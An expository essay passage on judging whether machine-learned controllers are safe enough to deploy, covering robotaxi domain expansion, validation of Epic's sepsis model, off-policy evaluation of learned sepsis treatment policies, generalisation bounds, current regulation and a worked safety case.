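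Expanding the domain in which a car may drive changes the mix of scenes it meets, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car that always mishandles closed lanes meets one on 1 in 10,000 trips on city streets, but on 1 in 500 trips once it uses freeways. Its failure rate from this cause rises from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent. A manufacturer cannot detect this increase in crash data from before the expansion, so it should test the scenes that will become more common before asking for approval.

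According to KQED, California's restriction covers testing as well as passenger service, and it will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. New evidence must therefore come from closed courses, simulation or freeways in other states. How much Waymo needs depends on how often its cars would meet closures. If the fleet passed 1,000 closures a week, a failure rate of 5 per cent would still mean 50 entries into closures a week, so the 59 clean encounters would be far too few. To bring the limit down to one entry a week, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without a failure. Most of those would have to be simulated, and Waymo would need paired trials on a closed course to show that the simulator predicts which closures its cars enter.

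## Judging a clinical prediction or treatment model

A hospital can judge a risk score more easily than a city can judge robotaxis, because it can run the score on its own patients before any doctor acts on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly skip this step with sepsis scores. The history of one widely used score suggests that they should test these scores locally first.

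### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model combines weighted items from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

Researchers usually judge a sepsis risk score by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

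Nurses and doctors are more likely to care about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really develop sepsis. If a threshold flags a share $s$ of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves a share $c$ of the others unflagged (its specificity), and a share $p$ of all patients develop sepsis, then

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

A sepsis model with 60 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity has a positive predictive value of 40 per cent where one patient in ten develops sepsis, but 11 per cent where one in fifty does. Its AUROC could be the same in both places.

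In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model over 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of 922,754 cases and obtained 0.65. It gave Epic's own reported range as 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. An AUROC therefore applies to one definition of the outcome and one group of patients.

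The Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. Sensitivity was about 41 per cent if an alert at any time counted as a success, but 14.7 per cent if sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert.

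### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees in place of a weighted sum, and a hospital can tune it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model beforehand. For each one, they found the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

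| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | Encounters with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere. But even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROC, four out of five flagged patients did not develop sepsis, because so few patients there did. At Oregon's sepsis rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 51 per cent. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is often more complex. Most cases began in the emergency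 department at Emory and MetroHealth, but later at the other two sites.

The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so alerts at the chosen threshold came in time for only about 42 per cent of all Michigan's sepsis patients.

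### Using another hospital's threshold

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's score at a hospital were halved, the AUROC would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag far fewer patients. A good AUROC at two hospitals therefore does not justify using the same threshold at both. Tuning did not solve this problem, since the four tuned models needed thresholds from 14 to 37.

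If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. How many fewer depends on the distribution of scores. As a rough illustration, suppose the share of patients who score above $t$ is $(1-t/100)^k$, with $k$ chosen to match the published sensitivity and specificity at each site. For every 1,000 encounters, this gives:

| Hospital and threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Other patients flagged |
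|---|---|---|
| Michigan, own threshold of 14 | 25 of 41 | 163 |
| Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 | 9 of 41 | 4 |
| Emory, own threshold of 37 | 21 of 35 | 58 |
| Emory, Michigan's threshold of 14 | 30 of 35 | 385 |

Michigan would lose most of its sepsis warnings, though staff there might welcome having fewer. Emory would catch more cases, but only 7 per cent of the patients it flagged would have sepsis.

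A threshold can also perform differently between groups of patients in the same hospital. Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals near Boston, ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model without local tuning and without showing the scores to staff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, to 31,951 hospital stays. It caught 67 per cent of cases in patients over 69 but only 35 per cent in those under 34. The lower figure is based on 19 of 54 cases, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 23 to 49 per cent, but still well below 67 per cent. The threshold also flagged 32 per cent of older patients without sepsis and under 1 per cent of younger ones. A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more of their cases, and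 they have so few false alarms that some increase would be acceptable.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most published figures are based on one result per hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 for sepsis prediction this way, with about six false alerts for every true one. They then made a separate prediction every hour, using the highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

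The count per stay is too favourable because it relies on knowing whether and when sepsis will begin, which nobody at the bedside knows. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alert two days earlier doesn't count against the model. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives them less time to set off an alert.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. An early false alert could mute a later one that would have come just before sepsis began. The muting rule is therefore part of the system being tested, as with a robot's chunk length.

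Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions four hours ahead. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wong and colleagues' sites had tuned the model and their study pooled predictions from the whole stay, whereas Tuttle and colleagues averaged hour by hour. Even with the smaller drop, staff at the four sites would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

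### Moving a model between intensive care units

Testing a model only after tuning it for a new hospital hides how much performance it loses when used there unchanged. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, using 216,536 intensive-care stays from three datasets: one from Switzerland, one from a single US centre and one from many US hospitals. They trained three kinds of neural network on one dataset and tested them on another. The unchanged networks had AUROCs between 0.597 and 0.689, compared with 0.701 to 0.767 for networks trained on all the local data.

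The researchers also compared 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output, across the datasets. Between the two US datasets, 29 differences were highly statistically significant, more than in either comparison with Switzerland. But with so many stays, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Only seven of the US differences were medium or large, compared with 16 and 18 in the Swiss comparisons. An assessor should therefore look at the size of a difference, and then at its cause. One type of white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in one dataset and from 0 to 10 per cent in the others, perhaps because the laboratories reported it differently. Converting the units might fix that without retraining the model.

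The best way to adapt a model depended on how much local data the hospital had:

| Local intensive-care stays | Approaches that ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retrain the imported model on local data, or pool the data of both hospitals |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Train on both hospitals' data while making the network's internal features similar for both (domain adaptation) |
| 32,000 or more | Pool the data of both hospitals, or train on local data alone |

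Fine-tuning, which adjusts the imported model more lightly and was the usual choice in earlier studies, consistently did worse than the leading approaches. A network trained from scratch on only 5 per cent of the Swiss data had an AUROC of 0.567, compared with 0.689 for one imported unchanged from the US hospitals, so a small hospital has good reason to start from someone else's model. But domain adaptation and pooling require the other hospital's patient records, which a vendor may be unable to share.

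These rankings are based on past records, using AUROC and a similar ranking measure. They do not cover the choice of threshold, so a hospital has to choose the threshold again after any adaptation.

### Treatment policies learned from records

A risk score leaves the treatment to the doctor. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model, the AI Clinician, that instead recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Reinforcement learning on hospital records determined the choice for each state, with a reward if the patient survived 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the model's choices had a higher estimated value,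 on average, than the doctors' decisions.

No patient had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so this value had to come from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Estimates of this kind are called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance weighting, the same reweighting that corrects for a changed mix of cases, applied here to decisions. If the record of patient $n$ contains states $s_t$ and treatments $a_t$, the weight is

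$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability of that treatment under the new policy and $\pi_b$ its probability under the doctors' practice. With $R_n$ as the patient's outcome, the weighted estimate of the policy's value is

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_n w_nR_n}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

If the policy always recommends a single treatment, $\pi_e$ is zero for every other treatment, so a patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once gets a weight of zero.

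Suppose 1,000 patients each need three treatment decisions, and 200 of them are severely ill. At each decision, the treatment doctors give matches the policy's recommendation half the time for the 800 milder patients, but only a tenth of the time for the severely ill. One in eight of the milder patients, or 100, therefore match the policy at all three decisions, each with a weight of $2^3=8$. Each severely ill patient has a one in 1,000 chance of matching at all three, with a weight of 1,000.

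Suppose also that 10 per cent of milder patients and 50 per cent of severe ones would die under the policy, or 18 per cent overall, compared with 16 per cent under the doctors' own treatment. The policy is worse, but in 82 per cent of such datasets no severe patient's treatment matches it. The estimated death rate is then about 10 per cent, so the policy looks much better than the doctors' treatment. If one severe patient's treatment does match, the effective sample size is about three patients out of 1,000, and the estimate is about 4 per cent if that patient survived and 60 per cent if that patient died.

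Real hospital stays involve more decisions, so the doctors' treatment matches the policy's less often throughout a stay. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis policy with 750 states and 25 treatments and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. They stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

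One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' own policy. This happened because the only patients whose care matched the no-treatment policy were those who never needed either treatment, and most of them survived.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician's own published results contained the same oddity. In most of its 500 repetitions, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors did. They argued that the weighting kept the hardest cases from counting against the AI Clinician, since a death could be left out of its score if it recommended something the doctors had not done. They also built their own version and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment while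 a patient's blood pressure stayed too low for hours.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimate for giving no drugs covers only the healthiest patients and cannot be compared with the other estimates. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because on average it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that the re-creation used a different model and a small fraction of the patients, and that one patient proves nothing. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

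The objection to the re-creation is fair, since the patient it left untreated is evidence about a different model from the AI Clinician. But Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the AI Clinician, had seen learned policies in their own experiments recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so an algorithm with no records of untreated ones can rate a rarely chosen option as better.

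The reply on weighting is less convincing, because a policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still match very few patients. As a safeguard, Komorowski and colleagues had limited the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. But this provides little support over a whole stay. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each of 13 decisions, only one patient in 8,192 would match it throughout. A further check found a death rate of 22.47 per cent in simulated patients, close to the real rate of 22.5 per cent. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the check provides little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely gave.

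Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to save lives.

### Newer policies and prospective evidence

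Matching patients' actual treatment to a model's recommendations is easier when the decision is simple. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule that decides each hour only whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the test patients, while doctors did so in 31 per cent. The odds of death were lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

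This result comes from a much larger sample than 25 patients, but doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the records omit. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, list several missing factors, including the choice of antibiotics and whether surgeons had removed the source of infection. The study's E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. For a common outcome, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly $\sqrt{0.81}=0.9$, or 1.11 when inverted, and the E-value is

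$$1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46.$$

A factor that made both the treatment and survival 1.46 times as likely could explain the entire benefit. Prompt control of the infection might well have effects that large.

Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds one whenever the norepinephrine dose falls. Twenty reductions would offset the penalty for one death, so a higher total reward does not guarantee more survivors. They add that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a much smaller and uncertain effect (risk ratio for death 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials are a reason to expect less from the rule, though they do not refute it because they did not test the learned timing.

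*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial in which hospitals alternate between two guidelines, starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The trial compares deaths within 28 days. The learned rule would start vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for doctors. The trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether the learned rule picks the right moment for each patient.

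Other learned policies are still based on past records. One example is the policy for steroid doses that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review published in September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation, with limited prospective use.

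*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides prospective evidence on how doctors respond to such advice. The researchers first evaluated a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases to decide. Those who saw the model's plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, whereas always following the model would have led to the best treatment 31.8 per cent of the time.

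Doctors can therefore correct much of a model's bad advice, at least in a written exercise with time to think. The "best" option in that exercise was the one that experts rated highest. The 2025 simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also lacked an objective standard, because nobody knows the correct dose for a given sepsis patient.

### Validating a model locally

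The hospital should begin with a silent trial, in which the model scores every patient in real time but staff don't see the scores. This tests the real data feed, including late laboratory results, and keeps alerts from changing the outcome. The usual definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, so a live alert can make the model look more accurate by prompting orders that help meet the definition. The trial should also record when doctors first suspected sepsis. At the four health systems, the median useful alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order.

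Next, the hospital sets its own threshold from these data and checks it on later patients. Estimating a sensitivity near 60 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 370 sepsis cases. Tufts would collect that many in four weeks, but would need almost a year and a half to collect as many from patients under 34. Reports should therefore give sensitivity and positive predictive value with an interval for each patient group, such as by age or by whether sepsis began before or after admission, so that readers can see where the evidence is thin. The number of alerts per nurse per shift, with muting switched on, shows whether staff could keep up.

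After the launch, the hospital should track the share of patients above the threshold each week. Calculating this share doesn't require a diagnosis, so the hospital can detect a changed laboratory method or a broken data feed within days. After a new antibiotic guideline, a new type of patient or a software update, the hospital should recheck sensitivity by having doctors who have not seen the scores review a sample of records. When Epic's customers moved to version 2, the four health systems kept the old version running silently. Before the next update, hospitals can run the new version silently first.

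Silent running is much less informative for a treatment policy. It shows how often the policy and the doctors disagree, and specialists can check those disagreements for dangerous doses, but it can't show what would have happened to patients under the policy. An assessor reading an off-policy estimate should check how many patients had most of the weight in the estimate, how ill they were and how long they stayed. An estimate based mostly on 25 mild cases doesn't justify using the policy to treat severe ones.

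A policy that passes these checks still needs a large randomised trial. If 40 per cent of patients die under usual care, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 35 per cent. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent power takes about 1,500 patients per group. If the true benefit is closer to the risk ratio of 0.95 from the earlier vasopressin trials, it takes about 9,300 per group. A trial that randomises whole hospitals needs even more patients.

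## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Trials with thousands of patients and millions of miles of test driving are expensive, and developers can reasonably ask why they must supply such evidence before release. The argument for requiring it starts from three premises:

1. Good training results do not limit the true risk.
2. Outside its data, a controller can fail without any warning in its output.
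3. Harm grows with the number of uses, and every copy of the software has the same faults.

The conclusion is that someone must show a bound on the risk before the controller is deployed. The evidence on overfitting and false confidence supports the first two premises, and the third is hard to dispute. But together they show only that nobody knows how much harm deployment will do. The conclusion also needs a moral premise, that nobody should impose an unknown risk on people who have not accepted it, and a practical one, that no other safeguard would limit the harm equally well. The second premise also counts against relying on a bound, because a bound covers only the distribution the data came from.

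EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has nearly made this argument official policy. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the agency tells applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds".

### From a failure limit to a decision

If a controller fails in at most a fraction $\bar R$ of uses, then $N$ uses produce at most $N\bar R$ failures on average. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a million uses could produce 1,000 failures. If a parcel depot pays 5 euros to redirect each mis-sorted parcel, that costs at most 5,000 euros, which the depot may accept. In drug dosing, if one wrong dose in ten causes a serious injury, the same limit allows 100 serious injuries per million doses.

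The assessor can also work backwards from the harm. If $h$ is the average harm from one failure, and $H$ is the most harm the operator will accept over $N$ uses, the controller needs

$$\bar R\le\frac{H}{Nh}.$$

To allow no more than one serious injury in a million doses, the controller's failure rate must therefore be at most 1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

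The approving authority also has to choose a confidence level. If it approves 100 controllers on limits that hold with 95 per cent confidence, it should expect up to five of those limits to be wrong. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes only 2.3 times as many failure-free trials.

Aviation regulators use fixed scales that tie the acceptable failure rate to the severity of the effect (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). A minor effect, such as slightly more work for the crew, may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Its failure counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for the signs. Dividing the permitted rate among the system's parts, and allowing for two signs per flight, gives the sign detector a target of 2 misses in 10,000 sign encounters.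 Demonstrating that rate would take about 15,000 different encounters without a miss.

Converting this target into a requirement for single images is harder. Suppose the detector examines 12 images of each sign, needs six detections to raise the alert, and misses the sign in a tenth of all images. If the misses are independent, it overlooks about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the target. If it instead misses the same tenth of the signs in every image, perhaps because those signs are dirty, it overlooks 10,000 in 100,000, even though its error rate per image is the same. Pai notes that current guidance does not make clear how developers should derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target.

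### Bounds that are too loose

A requirement for bounds could keep good systems out of use. EASA itself concedes that, for large models, bounds computed from training data are often too loose unless the amount of data is unreasonable. One of its examples uses the VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. With $N$ training cases, the margin is

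$$\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Even for a dimension of 10,000, which is small for a neural network, a margin of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence would require about 1.2 billion training cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin from about 23,000 fresh test cases, whatever the size of the model. For this reason EASA accepts bounds from the testing phase, although applicants then need a large test set as well as their training data. The objection therefore justifies rejecting some kinds of bound, but not releasing a controller without one.

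The case against relying on testing alone is much stronger when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. The usual aviation target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to show with 95 per cent confidence that they meet this target, even with no failures. For such functions, engineers have to design the system so that an error by the learned part cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. In Pai's example, the pilots provide that protection, so a far less demanding target is enough for the detector.

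### Sampling assumptions that fail in use

Strigini's warning about changes to a system or its use applies to every statistical bound, not just those based on test miles. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, similarly concludes that controlled testing alone does not represent real-world performance well enough.

Defenders of bounds can reply that a change in conditions undermines any evidence collected beforehand. A developer who presents 50 successful demonstrations also assumes that future cases will resemble them, but may never specify which ones. A bound at least makes the assumption explicit, so the operator can compare operating conditions with those in the sample.

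EASA suggests one way to make that comparison before release. The developer lists the conditions that matter, divides each into ranges, and counts the data in every combination. Six conditions with five ranges each give 15,625 combinations, so 20 cases per combination would require 312,500 in total. The count shows which combinations have no data, but only for the conditions on the list. EASA also warns that judging whether data are complete usually takes extensive expert work.

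This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because data from asphalt can't bound the failure rate on an untested resin floor. The operator has to keep the controller out of such conditions or allow for failure there. The case for deployment therefore includes both a bound on the failure rate and a restriction on use.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a system that is already safer than people also causes harm. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND report on test miles, made this argument with David Groves in 2017. They calculated that allowing driverless cars on the road once they are slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

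Their argument is a convincing reason not to demand perfection, but it depends on the cars being safer, which the evidence has to show. Suppose human drivers have ten serious crashes a month on the trips that robotaxis would take over. If robotaxis would halve that rate, each month of delay leads to five avoidable crashes, and if they would double it, each month of service adds ten. Starting at once reduces the expected number of crashes only if halving is more than twice as likely as doubling.

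Regulators should therefore consider the harm of waiting when they choose the limit. If the alternative is dangerous, they can accept a higher failure rate and a lower confidence level than they would for a new convenience. They can also approve only the uses for which the evidence is good. For example, Waymo's crash record on city streets is a reason to keep the cars running there, but it provides little evidence about how they handle closed freeway lanes.

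### Learning from a staged release

Supporters of staged release would start with a few uses, monitor the results and expand gradually. MHRA recommends planning this monitoring from the outset. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by the international device regulators' group IMDRF, also covers the whole life of a product. Real use has an advantage over a test because its cases come from the conditions the controller will face.

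An operator can use an upper confidence limit on the failure rate to decide how fast to expand deployment. After $N$ failure-free runs, the 95 per cent limit is about $3/N$. If the operator will accept one expected failure per stage at that rate, the next stage can have $N/3$ runs. Each failure-free stage therefore multiplies the total number of runs by 4/3. Starting from 300 failure-free trials, the operator would need about eight stages to reach 3,000 runs and a limit of 1 in 1,000. To keep the chance that any of these limits is wrong below 5 per cent, the operator has to divide the permitted error among the stages, which raises the number of stages to 15.

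Staged release reduces the testing needed beforehand but doesn't replace it, because the limit for the first stage still has to come from earlier testing. It also works only if failures are tolerable and quickly noticed. Depot staff notice a dropped parcel at once, but a hospital may take days to confirm that a model missed a case of sepsis, and the harm from a bad treatment policy may never be noticed in patients who were already very ill. If the developers update the controller between stages, the count starts again. Without rules for when to stop, a staged release can become a series of quick fixes, which was Philip Koopman's criticism of Waymo.

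### Proofs and safety layers

Some engineers would rather prove that a system is correct than estimate how often it fails. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A large table gives the right advice, such as a hard left turn, for each combination of inputs on a grid. The researchers train small networks to reproduce the table, check them at every grid point, and store the points where the networks are wrong in a separate table of exceptions. In use, the computer checks the exceptions first and runs a network only if the input isn't among them.

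The networks for horizontal manoeuvres were right at 99.65 per cent of about 2.2 million grid points, which left roughly 7,500 exceptions. The complete system stores these exceptions in a table, so it agrees with the original table at every grid point. A worse network would only make the exceptions table longer. For this problem, a proof of agreement is better than a bound that allows one error in 1,000.

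The guarantee requires a table with the right answer for every input. Nobody has such a table for camera images, and even the vehicle's 20 distances have too many combinations to list. The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, the system uses the advice for the nearest one, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for those inputs to future work. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice prevents collisions.

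In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a network has a stated property across a continuous range of inputs, for instance that it never advises a left turn when an intruding aircraft is close on the left. According to Christensen and colleagues, an early tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of collision-avoidance networks, but the computation grows exponentially with network size. They cite a later comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks. EASA considers such methods promising but, for now, limited to small regions of the input space.

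A simple safety layer can avoid the need to analyse the network. For the obstacle-avoiding vehicle, a hand-written rule could apply the brakes whenever something in its path is closer than one metre. Braking from 2.5 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.63 metres, so the vehicle stops in time if the sensor detects the obstacle and the brakes perform as assumed. This proof holds however the network steers, but the sensor may miss an obstacle such as a sheet of glass, and the developers still need trials to find out how often such misses happen. Where a developer can prove an important property, the assessor should use the proof and apply the statistical bound only to the proof's assumptions.

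### What rules and standards require

In the guidance considered here, only EASA asks for a numerical generalisation bound. The approach goes back to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a 2020 report that EASA wrote with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants state a bound during development and then verify it on test data. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Christensen and colleagues explain that EASA separates the bound developers must give in advance from the one they establish afterwards, and they expect the first to be difficult to give for large networks. These documents are guidance, not law. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's November 2025 proposal for formal specifications covers supervised and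 unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it. Providers must therefore test and document their systems, but the law sets no maximum failure rate and does not require a generalisation bound. These duties are not yet in force because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

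Under the United Nations rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026, manufacturers must show, in a documented argument, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They also need an audited safety management system and must monitor performance after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the rules with very different amounts of evidence, depending on what their national authority accepts. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation for vehicle approval, which takes effect for participating countries that do not object.

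The UN rules do not automatically change US law. Sidley reported that, as of March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, so federal law required neither a bound nor a safety argument for the driving software. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would create a clearer federal framework. States can require more, as California does with its deployment permits.

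In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for medical software that changes after approval. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will validate each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan combines a documented argument with testing. The manufacturer proposes the criteria for passing, and the guidance does not set a failure rate that applies to all devices. A performance bound for one model does not carry over to a retrained version, so a sound plan should include a fresh test set for every version.

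### A safety case for the obstacle-avoiding vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this invented example, the vehicle carries unbreakable parcels across a fenced indoor yard of foam-covered posts. The posts are randomly rearranged before every crossing. Each collision takes up ten minutes of staff time, and the operator will accept collisions in up to 20 per cent of crossings.

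| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | One frozen version of the controller; crossings of up to 12.5 metres, or five seconds; 20 to 40 posts, 5 to 20 centimetres in radius, placed by the generator used in testing; nobody inside the fence |
| Bound | 88 collisions in 1,000 fresh simulated fields, so at most 11.1% |
| Allowance for the simulator | In 200 fields both built and simulated, one real collision that the simulation did not predict, so at most 3.3% |
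| Allowance for new kinds of case | Objects the generator cannot produce, such as a pallet, in 6 of 300 earlier layouts, so at most 5% |
| Monitor | Staff record every collision and every unexpected object; opening the gate cuts power to the motors |
| Withdrawal | 20 collisions in a week of 100 crossings, a person inside the fence while the vehicle is moving, or any change to the scope |

Each of the three limits has 99 per cent confidence, so all three hold together with at least 97 per cent confidence. A real collision in a familiar field either has a matching collision in simulation or does not, so the limit for familiar fields is $11.1+3.3=14.4$ per cent. If the vehicle also fails whenever it meets a new kind of object, the limit in use is

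$$0.95\times14.4\%+5\%=18.7\%.$$

That is below the operator's 20 per cent. Over 1,000 crossings, it allows an average of up to 187 collisions and 31 hours of lost staff time.

These figures would be unacceptable if people could enter the yard during a crossing. The fence and the gate switch protect people, and both work even if the controller fails. The gate must be further from the vehicle's path than the vehicle can roll after losing power, and staff should test the switch every day.

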